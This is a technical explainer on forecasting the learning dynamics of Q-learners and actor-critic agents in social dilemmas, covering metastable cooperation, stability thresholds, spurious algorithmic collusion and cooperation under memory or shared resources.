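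To test it, they ran ordinary Q-learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 0.01 and T = 1, mostly at discount factors (γ) of 0 and 0.8. They also varied the level of the initial estimates while holding the initial policies fixed. The low level was the smallest payoff divided by 1 − γ, which is always zero here, and the high level was the largest payoff divided by 1 − γ, which is 25 at γ = 0.8. A starting probability of cooperating of 0.9, for example, requires Q_C to be about 2.2 above Q_D, so at γ = 0.8 the estimates started at either 1.1 and −1.1 or 26.1 and 23.9.

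With γ = 0, runs from the two levels took different paths but finished near the rest point. With γ = 0.8, they ended in oscillations that were not centred on it. Two runs at the low level took a long time to reach these oscillations. Agents that began at 0.5 and 0.48 soon reached a lopsided state, in which one almost never cooperated, and left it after about 70,000 rounds. For the pair that began at 0.9 and 0.7, apparent cooperation lasted about two million rounds. The pair then fell into the same lopsided state before it too began to oscillate.

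No run that started at the high level showed such a pause. *Explaining Metastable Cooperation in Independent Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Barfuss and Heitzig, 2026), the journal version, also presents the cooperation as transient.

### Why cooperation can last two million rounds

When the agent that starts with Q_C = 1.1 and Q_D = −1.1 faces a partner that cooperates 70% of the time, its average target is 2.1 + 0.8 × 1.1, or about 3.0, for cooperating and 3.8 + 0.8 × 1.1, or about 4.7, for defecting. Q_D is further below its target than Q_C. But the agent cooperates in 90% of rounds, so Q_C rises by about 0.017 per round on average and Q_D by only 0.006. The gap in favour of cooperation therefore widens, even though defection pays better.

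A wider gap makes defection rarer, so Q_D rises even more slowly. The partner goes through the same process from a weaker start. Once both agents almost always cooperate, Q_C approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is then actually worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but the agent's estimate, Q_D, dates from the early rounds.

Suppose that estimate has stalled at 3. The gap is 12, so at T = 1 the agent defects about six times in a million rounds, and its first defection comes after about 160,000 rounds on average. The reward is high, but the update raises Q_D by only 1% of the distance to 17, or 0.14. That makes the next defection about 15% more likely, so the next wait is a little shorter. These waits add up to about 1.3 million rounds before the agent defects regularly, the same order of magnitude as the pause in the simulated run.

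The wait grows exponentially with the gap. At T = 1, each extra point multiplies it by roughly 2.7, so three or four extra points can lengthen it from 70,000 rounds to two million. The length of any single wait depends heavily on a few early random choices. At T = 10, an agent with a gap of 12 would still defect in 23% of rounds and quickly correct its mistake.

The discount factor matters because raising it increases the scale of the estimates. With γ = 0, mutual cooperation has a value of 3. Even if Q_D were still at −1, the gap would be only 4, so the agent would defect about once in 56 rounds and cooperation would break down after about a thousand rounds. With γ = 0.97, mutual cooperation has a value of 100. In the deterministic model, two agents that started at 0.9 with this discount factor cooperated for longer than any feasible simulation, although mutual cooperation is not a rest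 point there either.

Whether the trap forms depends on the initial estimates. When they start low, each update tends to raise them, so the action the agent takes more often gains an advantage just from being taken. When they start at 25, above anything the agents can sustain, updates tend to lower them. The estimate for the more frequent action then falls faster, which pushes the policy back towards the middle. Goll and colleagues saw this in their runs, where paths from low estimates stayed at the edges of the range of policies and paths from high estimates first gathered near its centre.

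### From a long pause to a cycle

The lopsided state works in a similar way, except that the estimate for cooperating is the one left behind. Goll and colleagues explain it with the run that began at 0.5 and 0.48.

Both agents' estimates, Q_C and Q_D, start near zero and rise. Defecting earns a higher reward, so Q_D rises faster than Q_C for both agents, and both cooperate less. The second agent starts with a slightly lower probability of cooperating and gets close to zero first.

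The second agent now defects in almost every round. Against it, the first agent's correct values are 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and with that gap of 1 it cooperates about 27% of the time. Against a partner that cooperates this often, the second agent's correct values are about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting. If its estimates matched these values, it would cooperate about 22% of the time. But because it rarely cooperates, its estimate for defecting soon reaches 10.4 while its estimate for cooperating stays far below 9.1. During this phase the second agent earns about 2.1 per round and the first about 0.7, which an observer could easily mistake for settled exploitation.

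The second agent does cooperate now and then, and each time it raises Q_C a little. After tens of thousands of rounds the gap has closed enough for it to cooperate noticeably more often. The following steps then produce the cycle:

1. The first agent earns more from both actions, because its partner cooperates more.
2. It defects in most rounds, so its estimate for defecting rises much faster than its estimate for cooperating, and its own cooperation falls almost to zero.
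3. The second agent's rewards drop. It too has been mostly defecting, so its estimate for defecting falls quickly, while its estimate for cooperating hardly moves.
4. The second agent's gap closes further and its cooperation shoots up.

The two agents have now swapped roles, and the process starts again with a shorter period. Each agent's estimates lag, so it keeps adjusting to behavior that its partner has already changed.

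This also shows why γ affects the outcome even though it cancels out of the simple equation. When a partner switches from always defecting to always cooperating, the correct value of defecting rises from 1 to 5 if γ is 0, and from 5 to 25 if γ is 0.8. In both cases, the true advantage of defecting over cooperating is only 1 to 2 points. At γ = 0.8, a moderate lag between the learner's estimates for the two actions can easily outweigh that advantage.

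### When the rest point loses its stability

In the model of Goll and colleagues, the oscillations at T = 1 begin at a discount factor of about 0.75 because the rest point loses stability there, in a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. In the simple equation, the rest point is stable at every discount factor.

A short calculation reproduces the threshold. Let the first agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting lie c and d above their rest-point values, and let the second agent's lie equally far below. Write x for the probability of cooperating at the rest point and k for x(1 − x)/T, which measures how strongly a policy responds to a change in the gap. For small deviations and a small learning rate, the four-estimate model becomes

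dc/dt = αx[−(1 + 3k)c + (γ + 3k)d]

dd/dt = α(1 − x)[−4kc + (γ − 1 + 4k)d].

The term 4kd feeds the instability. If the first agent overvalues defecting, the second undervalues it and cooperates more, which makes the first agent's defections pay better. The term (γ − 1)d pulls the estimate back, but only weakly when γ is close to 1. The estimate for cooperating could restore the balance, except that it changes slowly because x is small. The deviations grow when

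γ > 1 − 4k + x(1 + 3k)/(1 − x).

At T = 1, with x = 0.227 and k = 0.175, the right-hand side is 0.75. Other temperatures give different thresholds.

| Temperature T | Cooperation at the rest point | Discount factor above which it is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.46 | none |

Above a temperature of about 1.4, the rest point is stable for every discount factor below 1. Lowering the temperature can raise or lower the stability threshold, so a designer cannot assume that slightly reducing exploration will make a system slightly less stable. These thresholds are specific to this payoff table.

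In the deterministic model, two agents with exactly equal estimates would stay equal and eventually reach the rest point, even at γ = 0.8. Actual learners sample their actions, so their estimates differ within a few rounds. A forecaster who models one agent and assumes the other is identical will miss the oscillations.

The condition applies only to small deviations from the rest point. Below the threshold, agents that start far from the rest point can still spend a long time in a metastable state before they approach it. Goll and colleagues suggest adding a noise term to the model to better predict when agents leave such a state and the average period of the oscillations.

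### A check to run before trusting the simple equation

The equation of Tuyls and colleagues includes neither the level of the initial estimates nor the discount factor, so a forecaster with access to the learners can test whether the equation applies by changing both.

The first step is to add the same number to all the initial estimates, which leaves the gaps between them and the starting policies unchanged. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at γ = 0.8, 0 and 25 are good levels to compare. If the initial values are hard to change, adding a constant to every reward also works. At γ = 0.8, adding 1 to each reward is equivalent to starting all the estimates 5 points lower. The second step is to repeat the runs with a discount factor of 0 and with the one the system will use.

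Some programs multiply each reward by 1 − γ to keep the estimates on the same scale as the rewards, as Barfuss does in the 2021 article. Changing γ then also changes the effective temperature. At γ = 0.8 and T = 1, the rest point is 0.43 instead of 0.227, even if the agent updates every estimate in every round. Multiplying T by 1 − γ as well keeps the comparison fair.

Single runs vary widely, so it helps to run each combination several times with different random seeds. Goll and colleagues used five runs for each starting point. All four estimates are worth recording along with the policies, because a policy can look flat while the estimate for a rare action is still moving slowly towards its target. That estimate needs roughly 1/(απ) rounds to get close, where π is the action's current probability. At α = 0.01 and a probability of one in 10,000, this is a million rounds, and you can't tell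 from a shorter run whether the policy has reached a rest point or only paused.

If only the path changes, as it did at γ = 0, the forecaster can still use the equation's rest point but not its time scale. If the final behaviour changes, the simple equation does not apply, and the forecaster has to either track all the estimates or switch the learners to one of the adjusted algorithms.

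## Forecasting for Q-learners that explore at a fixed rate

Many Q-learners use epsilon-greedy exploration instead of Boltzmann exploration. The agent takes the action with the higher estimated value, its preferred action, except in a fixed share ε of rounds, when it picks at random. With two actions, half of the random picks land on the preferred action, so the agent takes that action with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 95% and 5%.

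An epsilon-greedy learner's probability of cooperating has only two possible values, and it jumps from one to the other when the learner's estimates for cooperating and defecting cross. A gap of 0.001 between the estimates has the same effect as a gap of 10. The replicator equation and its Boltzmann version both describe a probability that changes smoothly, so neither can reproduce these jumps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Boltzmann equation never settles at a cooperation probability above one half, whereas epsilon-greedy learners can cooperate in more than 90% of rounds for as long as they keep learning.

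### Joining the pieces

As long as neither agent's preferred action changes, both policies are constant and the average updates are simple. If both agents prefer cooperation, each agent's estimates change at the rates

dQ_C/dt = α(1 − ε/2)[E_C + γQ_C − Q_C]

dQ_D/dt = α(ε/2)[E_D + γQ_C − Q_D],

where E_C and E_D are the average rewards against a partner that cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2. If both prefer defection, the factors 1 − ε/2 and ε/2 trade places, the partner cooperates with probability ε/2, and γQ_D replaces γQ_C. Two more sets of equations cover the cases where the agents' preferences differ.

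Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, justify these equations with a fluid limit. They let the agents update n times as often, with steps 1/n as large. As n grows, the learners' path converges in probability to the solution of the equations over any finite time, much as it does for Cross learners. This holds only while the path stays inside one region, where each agent's preferred action stays the same.

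Banchio and Mantegazza handle the boundaries between regions with a method that the mathematician Aleksei Filippov developed for equations with jumps. It compares the directions of motion on the two sides. If both lead across the boundary the same way, the path crosses. If both lead away from it, no path arrives there. If both lead towards it, the path cannot leave and slides along the boundary, so the two estimates stay equal as they rise or fall. The sliding velocity is an average of the velocities on the two sides, weighted to keep the estimates equal. The weight on the cooperative side is the share of time the agents prefer cooperation.

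*Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) had already used sliding to analyse such learners. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner, two Q-learners never settled and mostly cooperated. Two learners that instead followed the gradient of their rewards ended up defecting. Wunder and colleagues found that the outcome for Q-learners depends on their starting estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza added a formula for when cooperation is possible.

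### The investment game

In their game, two agents each get 2 dollars to keep or invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally whether or not they invested.

| | Partner invests | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invests | 2g, 2g | g, 2 + g |
| Agent keeps | 2 + g, g | 2, 2 |

Keeping the money always earns 2 − g more than investing it, so investing is cooperation and keeping is defection. This is the donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, with 2 added to every payoff. The added 2 raises all the estimates equally in the long run and does not affect which action an agent prefers.

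Banchio and Mantegazza simulated pairs of learners with ε = 0.1, a learning rate α of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. All the starting estimates were optimistic, meaning they were above 2g/(1 − γ), the value of cooperating together forever. They ran 100 simulations for each value of g according to the text, but 1,000 according to a figure caption. The agents learned mutual defection only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with short, irregular spells of mutual defection.

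### The threshold

To explain this, Banchio and Mantegazza assume that the two agents start with identical estimates. Under the averaged equations the estimates then stay identical, and only two regions matter. Their Proposition 1 says that mutual defection is always a resting state, and that a second resting state exists when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

In the second state both estimates are equal, and the agents prefer cooperation at least half the time. (Two passages elsewhere in the paper reverse the inequality, but the proof in its appendix and the simulations agree with the proposition.)

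*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives the threshold for the donation game as 1 − √(c/b). Setting b = g and c = 2 − g turns one formula into the other.

At g = 1.8, c/b is 0.2/1.8, or one ninth, so the threshold for ε is 1 − 1/3 = 0.667. The cooperative state would be ruled out only if the agents chose at random in two thirds of all rounds. Banchio and Mantegazza note that researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less. At ε = 0.1, the condition becomes (2 − g)/g < 0.81, which holds for every g above about 1.105.

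| Growth factor g | Threshold for ε | Probability of cooperating in the second state, at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | no such state |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The highest possible value in the last column is 0.95, because an agent that prefers cooperation still defects in 5% of rounds. The agents cooperate 5% of the time until g passes 1.105, when the second state appears with cooperation already at about 50%.

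Neither the learning rate nor the discount factor appears in the threshold. The starting estimates decide which of the two states the agents reach. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, when exploration is very rare the agents end in defection only if they start out preferring it and their estimate for cooperating is below the long-run value of mutual defection. At g = 1.8 and γ = 0.9, that value is 20, while permanent mutual cooperation is worth 36, so the optimistic starts in the simulations favoured cooperation. (Under Boltzmann exploration it was low starting estimates that produced long spells of cooperation.)

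### Correlated errors

In the cooperative state at g = 1.8, with the simulation parameters, all the estimates are close to 35.1. While both agents prefer cooperation, defecting gives a higher reward, so each agent's estimate for defecting rises relative to its estimate for cooperating, but only by about 0.0005 per round because an agent defects in 5% of rounds.

Eventually one agent's estimate for defecting exceeds its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect. Its partner now earns 1.8 from cooperating instead of 3.6, so the partner's estimate for cooperating drops and it soon defects too. Defecting then earns each agent 2 instead of 3.8. Since both now defect in 95% of rounds, their estimates for defecting fall quickly, by about 0.063 per round relative to those for cooperating. The estimates for cooperating hardly change and still reflect the period when the partner cooperated.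 Both agents' estimates for defecting soon fall below those for cooperating, and they return to cooperating at almost the same time.

The estimated value of defection relative to cooperation falls about 134 times as fast as it rises. The rises and falls balance when the agents prefer cooperation in 134 of every 135 rounds, the weight given by the sliding calculation. In the fluid limit, the cycles shrink to a single point.

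Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes it as persistent, correlated estimation errors that occur when agents explore infrequently. The agents explore independently, but each agent's rewards depend on both agents' actions, so their estimates become wrong at the same time and in the same direction.

The threshold can be explained by how correlated the two agents' actions must be. In the cooperative state, an agent's average reward from cooperating must equal its average reward from defecting, or its estimates of their values would move apart. Defecting earns c more against the same partner behaviour, so the partner must cooperate more often when the agent cooperates than when it defects, and the two frequencies must differ by c/b. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the partner cooperates in 95.0% of the rounds in which the agent cooperates and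 83.9% of those in which it defects. The difference is 0.111, which matches the c/b value of 0.2/1.8. Two agents that always share a preferred action but explore independently can produce a difference of at most (1 − ε)². Cooperation is possible only if this maximum exceeds c/b, which gives ε < 1 − √(c/b).

The learner is making the same mistake as a forecaster who averages each action's reward over a whole run.

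The formula doesn't apply directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, because the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does. Repeating the calculation with those payoffs gives a threshold of about 0.35. At ε = 0.1, agents in the cooperative state cooperate in about 90% of rounds, although defection has a higher payoff in every round.

### Equal update speeds

Exploration matters because it sets how quickly an agent updates each estimate. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that updates all its estimates at the same speed will come to prefer its dominant action, the one that pays best whatever the others do. The proof covers any number of opponents, even if they use other algorithms. With equal speeds, the estimates for cooperating and defecting average over the same partner behaviour, so changes in that behaviour affect them alike. The estimate for defecting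 then gradually moves ahead and stays there because defecting pays more.

One way to equalise the speeds is to update both estimates every round, using the reward that the unchosen action would have earned against the partner's actual move. An ordinary Q-learner can do this only if it can work out that reward or is given it. Banchio and Mantegazza give the example of Google's display advertising auctions, after which Google tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won.

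Batches also narrow the difference in how often an agent updates its estimates for cooperating and defecting. An agent that defects in 5% of rounds updates its estimate for defecting 5% of the time if it learns after every round, but 79% of the time if it learns after every batch of 30 rounds. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the averaged equations have no cooperative state once batches contain 30 rounds or more. An engineer who introduces batches to make training more stable could therefore turn a cooperating pair into a defecting one without changing the rewards or the exploration rate.

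### Agents that differ

Real learners don't keep identical estimates, because they sample different actions. When Banchio and Mantegazza started the two agents from different values, the averaged equations became chaotic, and a tiny change in one starting estimate eventually led to a completely different path. The point where both agents were indifferent between their actions was no longer a resting state, but a simulated path still spent over 90% of its time near it. The formula for identical agents also predicted the share of cooperation in the simulations reasonably well. A forecaster can use it to estimate how often the agents will cooperate, but not when they will next start defecting. The proof assumes identical agents, so only simulations support using the formula for unequal ones.

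The learning rate α also matters more than the threshold implies. In the defection state at g = 1.8, the two estimates differ by only 0.2. By a rough calculation, random rewards make this difference fluctuate by about 0.17 when α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, so real learners can leave a state that is stable under the averaged equations. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, analyses memoryless learners as their experimentation approaches zero and finds a formula in which the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether they learn to cooperate or defect.

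According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), theorists have proved convergence to cooperation only for a narrow range of parameters. Banchio and Mantegazza's result is narrow because it assumes identical starts and vanishing steps, but it covers a wide range of payoffs, including nearly 90% of the possible values of g at ε = 0.1.

The agents must also act at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulated two firms whose Q-learners changed prices at random times. Whenever one firm updated its price, the other updated at the same time with probability q. Memoryless learners did not collude when q was low, because they could not switch to high prices together. The threshold would therefore overpredict cooperation between agents that run on separate schedules.

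### The same mechanism with prices

Banchio and Mantegazza apply their analysis to two firms that sell the same product, have no production costs, and choose between a price of 0.5 and a price of 2. Customers buy 3 − p units at the lower price p, and firms that charge the same price split the sales. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means keeping prices high.

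Firms that update only the estimate for the price they charged can settle on either price, depending on where they start, while firms that update both estimates always end at 0.5. The calculation used for the other payoff tables gives a threshold of about ε = 0.27 here. At ε = 0.1, firms in the collusive state charge the high price in about 91% of rounds.

The contrast also appears in a larger market that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated earlier, in which firms have a unit cost of 2 and choose among 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. The simulated firms kept prices above the competitive level when they updated only the estimate for the price they chose. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that with equal update speeds and a small ε, the firms learn one of the two lowest prices above cost, 2.03 or 2.13.

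In another simulation, two advertisers learned which search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, and more than half of the 50 runs ended with both doing so. In 18 runs, each advertiser learned not to bid on the keyword tied to the other's brand. Dividing the market this way earned each of them 0.6 per round instead of 0.3.

It is unclear how often this happens in real markets. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites work in which Q-learners with enough epsilon-greedy exploration did not collude, which is consistent with the threshold.

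### Whether this is cooperation

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* treats the cooperative state as an artefact, "merely sustained by insufficient exploration and biased value estimates", and looks for conditions in which agents really benefit from cooperating. Abada and Lambin, as discussed in *Learning to Charge More*, similarly attribute the seemingly collusive prices of Q-learners to imperfect exploration. Conjeaud and colleagues report that economists call this kind of collusion "spurious", to distinguish it from collusion in which firms remember past prices and punish undercutting.

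Banchio and Mantegazza do call it collusion. They argue that the outcomes in such a market are indistinguishable from those in a market where firms monitor each other imperfectly and punish price cuts, with customers paying the high price in both.

The state counts as cooperation for predicting what the agents will do and earn, and a forecast of defection would be wrong for as long as training continues under the same conditions. But this cooperation is poor evidence of what an agent will do with a different partner. A simple test is to freeze one agent's policy while it prefers cooperation and let the other keep learning. The frozen partner no longer joins in the spells of defection, so nothing pulls down the learner's estimate of the value of defecting. The learner soon prefers defection and keeps exploiting its partner.

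## Adding memory and a responsive environment

Memoryless epsilon-greedy learners can cooperate only because their value estimates are wrong. Agents that remember past moves can have a real reason to cooperate. If the partner responds to a defection in the next round, the defector can lose more than it gained. The same can happen when defection damages a resource that both agents depend on. Defection still has the higher payoff in the one-round table in both cases, so a replicator equation built on that table predicts a collapse of cooperation that may never happen.

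In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner loses 1. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating only if both agents cooperated in the previous round. An agent that starts defecting earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 2 in every round. If each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, those rewards are worth 2/(1 − γ) in total, or 20 when γ is 0.9. The forecaster therefore has to compare discounted long-run returns.

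The policy also now needs a separate probability of cooperating for each state, meaning each situation the agent can observe before it acts. With one round of memory, the four states are CC, CD, DC and DD, where the agent's own last move is written first. In a game with a shared resource, the state can be the condition of the resource.

### One replicator equation in each state

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, derive the equations for actor-critic learners. Such a learner has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a table of estimated returns, q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every round, the critic updates the entry for the state and action that just occurred:

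q(s, a) becomes q(s, a) + α_Q[r + γv(s′) − q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and v(s′) is the average of the critic's estimates in that state, weighted by the current policy. The actor then multiplies the probability of each action in each state by e^(α_X q(s, a)) and rescales the results to sum to one. With two actions, the log odds of cooperating in state s change by exactly

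α_X[q(s, C) − q(s, D)].

Now suppose that α_X is much smaller than α_Q, and that α_Q is itself small. The policies then hardly move while the critic learns, so its estimates settle at the true returns Q(s, a) under everyone's current policies. These returns satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. R is the expected reward and T the probability of moving to s′, both averaged over the partner's current behaviour, and V(s′) is the agent's expected return from s′ onwards. Replacing q with Q and converting the log odds back into a probability gives

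dx_s/dt = α_X x_s(1 − x_s)[Q(s, C) − Q(s, D)].

This is the replicator equation with returns in place of rewards, and each agent has one for each state. The states are independent at γ = 0 but interact at higher values, because changing a policy in one state changes the returns from actions that lead to that state. To compute a path, the forecaster solves the linear equations for Q at the current policies, moves every x_s a small step, and repeats.

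Geng and colleagues also encourage the agents to explore by rewarding randomness in the policy with strength η. This subtracts η ln(x_s/(1 − x_s)) inside the square brackets, as the temperature does for Boltzmann Q-learners. They prove that without this term, no rest point where every action has positive probability is asymptotically stable, so only outcomes at the edges of the policy space can attract all nearby paths.

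### What fails when policies change too fast

If the actor learns about as fast as the critic, the critic's estimates lag behind the partner's behaviour, as a standard Q-learner's do. For example, the actor may keep defecting after mutual cooperation because the critic learned the value of defecting before the partner began to retaliate. Geng and colleagues warn that such inaccurate values bias the policy updates. The forecaster then has to track the critic's estimates as well as the policies.

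Making α_X smaller than α_Q isn't enough, because the critic updates an entry only when that state and action occur. A rarely used entry can take a million rounds to catch up. If cooperating and defecting differ in value by 10 in such a state, α_X must be well below 10⁻⁷ to keep the policy there nearly constant for that long.

The batch learning algorithm that Barfuss compared at several batch sizes achieves the separation differently, by keeping two tables of values. The agent acts on one table, which stays fixed during a batch, and uses the batch to update the other.

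Even a very large difference in speed does not guarantee that the equations predict the learners' path accurately. Geng and colleagues simulated a two-state version of Matching Pennies without exploration, using α_Q = 0.01 and α_X = 0.0000001. The learners stayed close to the predicted path at γ = 0 and γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.95 they followed it at first and then diverged, because the equations become chaotic and magnify tiny differences. With η = 0.1, the equations were not chaotic at any discount factor examined.

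### Testing whether a profile is stable

A forecaster can find the stable outcomes without computing any paths. The test in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* applies to a profile, which assigns one action to every agent in every state. It has three steps:

1. Compute each agent's return from every state if everyone follows the profile.
2. For each agent and state, compute the return from taking the other action once and then following the profile again.
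3. Accept the profile only if the prescribed action is strictly better in every state, including states that never arise while everyone follows it.

A profile that passes is asymptotically stable for actor-critic learners, and also for epsilon-greedy Q-learners when the returns are calculated with their exploration included. Near such a profile, small changes in the Q-values do not change which actions have the highest Q-values. Each Q-learner's partners therefore behave in a fixed way, and its estimates converge as they would for a single agent. If the prescribed action is strictly worse in any state, Q-learning has no equilibrium in which the profile's actions have the highest Q-values.

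With b = 3, c = 1 and no exploration, the calculations are short.

**Grim trigger.** After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 2/(1 − γ) and defecting is worth 3, so cooperating is better only if the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. After any defection the partner will defect, so cooperating would lower the agent's payoff by 1 without changing the partner's later moves.

**Win-stay, lose-shift** cooperates if both agents made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. An agent that defects against it earns 3, then both agents defect for one round, and then cooperation resumes. Only the first two rounds differ, so cooperating is better if 2 + 2γ > 3, which requires a discount factor γ above 1/2. The comparison is the same after mutual defection.

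Under tit-for-tat, each agent copies its partner's last move, so if one agent defects once, its rewards alternate between 3 and −1. Cooperating instead would earn it (3γ − 1)/(1 − γ²) more, and this difference is the same in all four states. Above γ = 1/3, an agent does better by cooperating even after its partner defects, where tit-for-tat prescribes defection. Below 1/3, it does better by always defecting. Tit-for-tat is therefore not an equilibrium for these learners.

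Exploration changes the thresholds, because accidental moves interrupt cooperation and sometimes restore it.

| Profile | Stable without exploration | Stable at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | at every γ | at every γ |
| Grim trigger | γ above 0.33 | γ between 0.39 and 0.97 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ above 0.50 | γ above 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | never | never |
| Always cooperate | never | never |

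Grim trigger is stable only up to a certain discount factor, because an agent's partner occasionally cooperates by accident. Above that point, the agent does better by cooperating after a defection, since such an accident would then restart mutual cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift has no such upper limit, but it is not stable at any discount factor once ε exceeds about 0.23.

These thresholds don't apply to other payoff tables. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, grim trigger requires a discount factor γ above 1/2. Win-stay, lose-shift requires 3 + 3γ > 5 + γ, which no discount factor below 1 satisfies.

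A population can also keep cooperating without settling on one strategy. In another simulation in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, with b = 5 and c = 1, a population of actor-critic learners chose among 100 strategies that react to the partner's last move. From a uniformly random start, the agents moved first to always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. After that, they cycled among several strategies while cooperating almost all the time.

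### When defection degrades a resource

The same test works for agents that observe only the condition of a shared resource. In a two-state donation game with c = 1, cooperating gives the partner 3 while the resource is productive and 1.5 while it is degraded. The resource is productive in the next round if both agents cooperate and degraded if either defects.

In one candidate profile, both agents cooperate only while the resource is productive. A single defection then ends cooperation for good, so the comparison is again 2/(1 − γ) against 3, and the threshold for γ is 1/3. In another, they cooperate in both states. Defecting then gains an agent 1 now and reduces its benefit in the next round by 1.5, after which the resource recovers. Cooperation is better if 1.5γ > 1, so the threshold is 2/3. At ε = 0.1, this threshold rises to 0.74.

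Unconditional cooperation is never stable when agents remember only moves, because a partner that always cooperates never responds to a defection. It can be stable in this game because a defector's loss comes through the resource. Always defecting is also stable, so above 2/3 the game has three stable profiles when exploration is rare, and a forecaster cannot tell from the test which one the agents will reach.

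Larger groups make cooperation harder to sustain. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* also covers a public goods game, in which k agents share the proceeds of their contributions equally. Contributions grow by a factor of r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one. The probability of degradation equals the share of defectors, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states is stable if k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) and γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With factors of 2.8 and 1.2 and γ close to 1, the limit is about 4.4 agents. In simulations with these values, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

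### When exploration removes the defecting outcome

Geng and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with slower recovery. In the productive state, the agents play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Any defection degrades the environment, and neither agent earns anything until the environment recovers. Recovery has a probability of 0.05 per round, whatever the agents do. At γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 40, while defecting once and then cooperating again is worth about 16.

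With weak exploration (η = 0.5), there were two stable outcomes, one cooperative and one defecting, and the agents reached the cooperative one from only about half of the policy space. At η = 1.5, the defecting outcome disappeared, and the agents reached cooperation from every start in which both actions had positive probability. Stronger exploration, at η = 3 and η = 5.5, weakened cooperation.

Solving the state-by-state equation for two agents with equal policies gives the cooperation rates in the productive state.

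| Exploration η | Probability of cooperating at each stable outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 or nearly 1 |
| 1.5 | nearly 1 |
| 3 | 0.52 or nearly 1 |
| 5.5 | 0.51 |

By the same calculation, the defecting outcome disappears as η rises past about 0.9. An outcome with slightly more than half cooperation appears at about 2.0, and the highly cooperative one disappears at about 4.7. A designer who wants to guarantee cooperation therefore has to keep η roughly between 0.9 and 2.0. Rescaling the rewards moves this range, as it does with a temperature.

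Exploration pulls both agents towards cooperating half the time. That helps only if cooperation has a higher payoff than defection when both choose at random, and here the margin is only about 0.1. At γ = 0.5 cooperation has no such advantage, and the equation then has a stable outcome with less than 50% cooperation at every positive level of exploration. A forecaster can check this condition before recommending more exploration as a remedy for defection.

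### Q-learners that remember one round

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui, 2021) examines agents that remember one round and take turns learning their best strategy. Among deterministic strategies, win-stay-lose-shift, grim trigger and always defecting can each be an equilibrium when both agents use it. The stability test identifies the same three. But most Q-learners learn at the same time, and whether they reach a cooperative equilibrium depends on details the test doesn't include.

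*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that epsilon-greedy Q-learning can move agents from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. The experiments use the investment game with g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, where permanent defection is worth 5 and permanent cooperation is worth 9. At these settings, the proof for the case without exploration requires the initial Q-value of cooperating to be between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection, and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation.

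While the agents always defect, only their estimate for defecting after mutual defection changes, and it falls towards 5. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating in that state, both agents cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until it also drops below the estimate for cooperating, and the agents then play win-stay, lose-shift.

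The proof relies on self-play, in which both agents use the same table of estimates and therefore change strategy together. Two independent learners would usually change at different times, and the first to cooperate would meet a defector. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which independent learners still cooperated most of the time, although they kept changing strategies.

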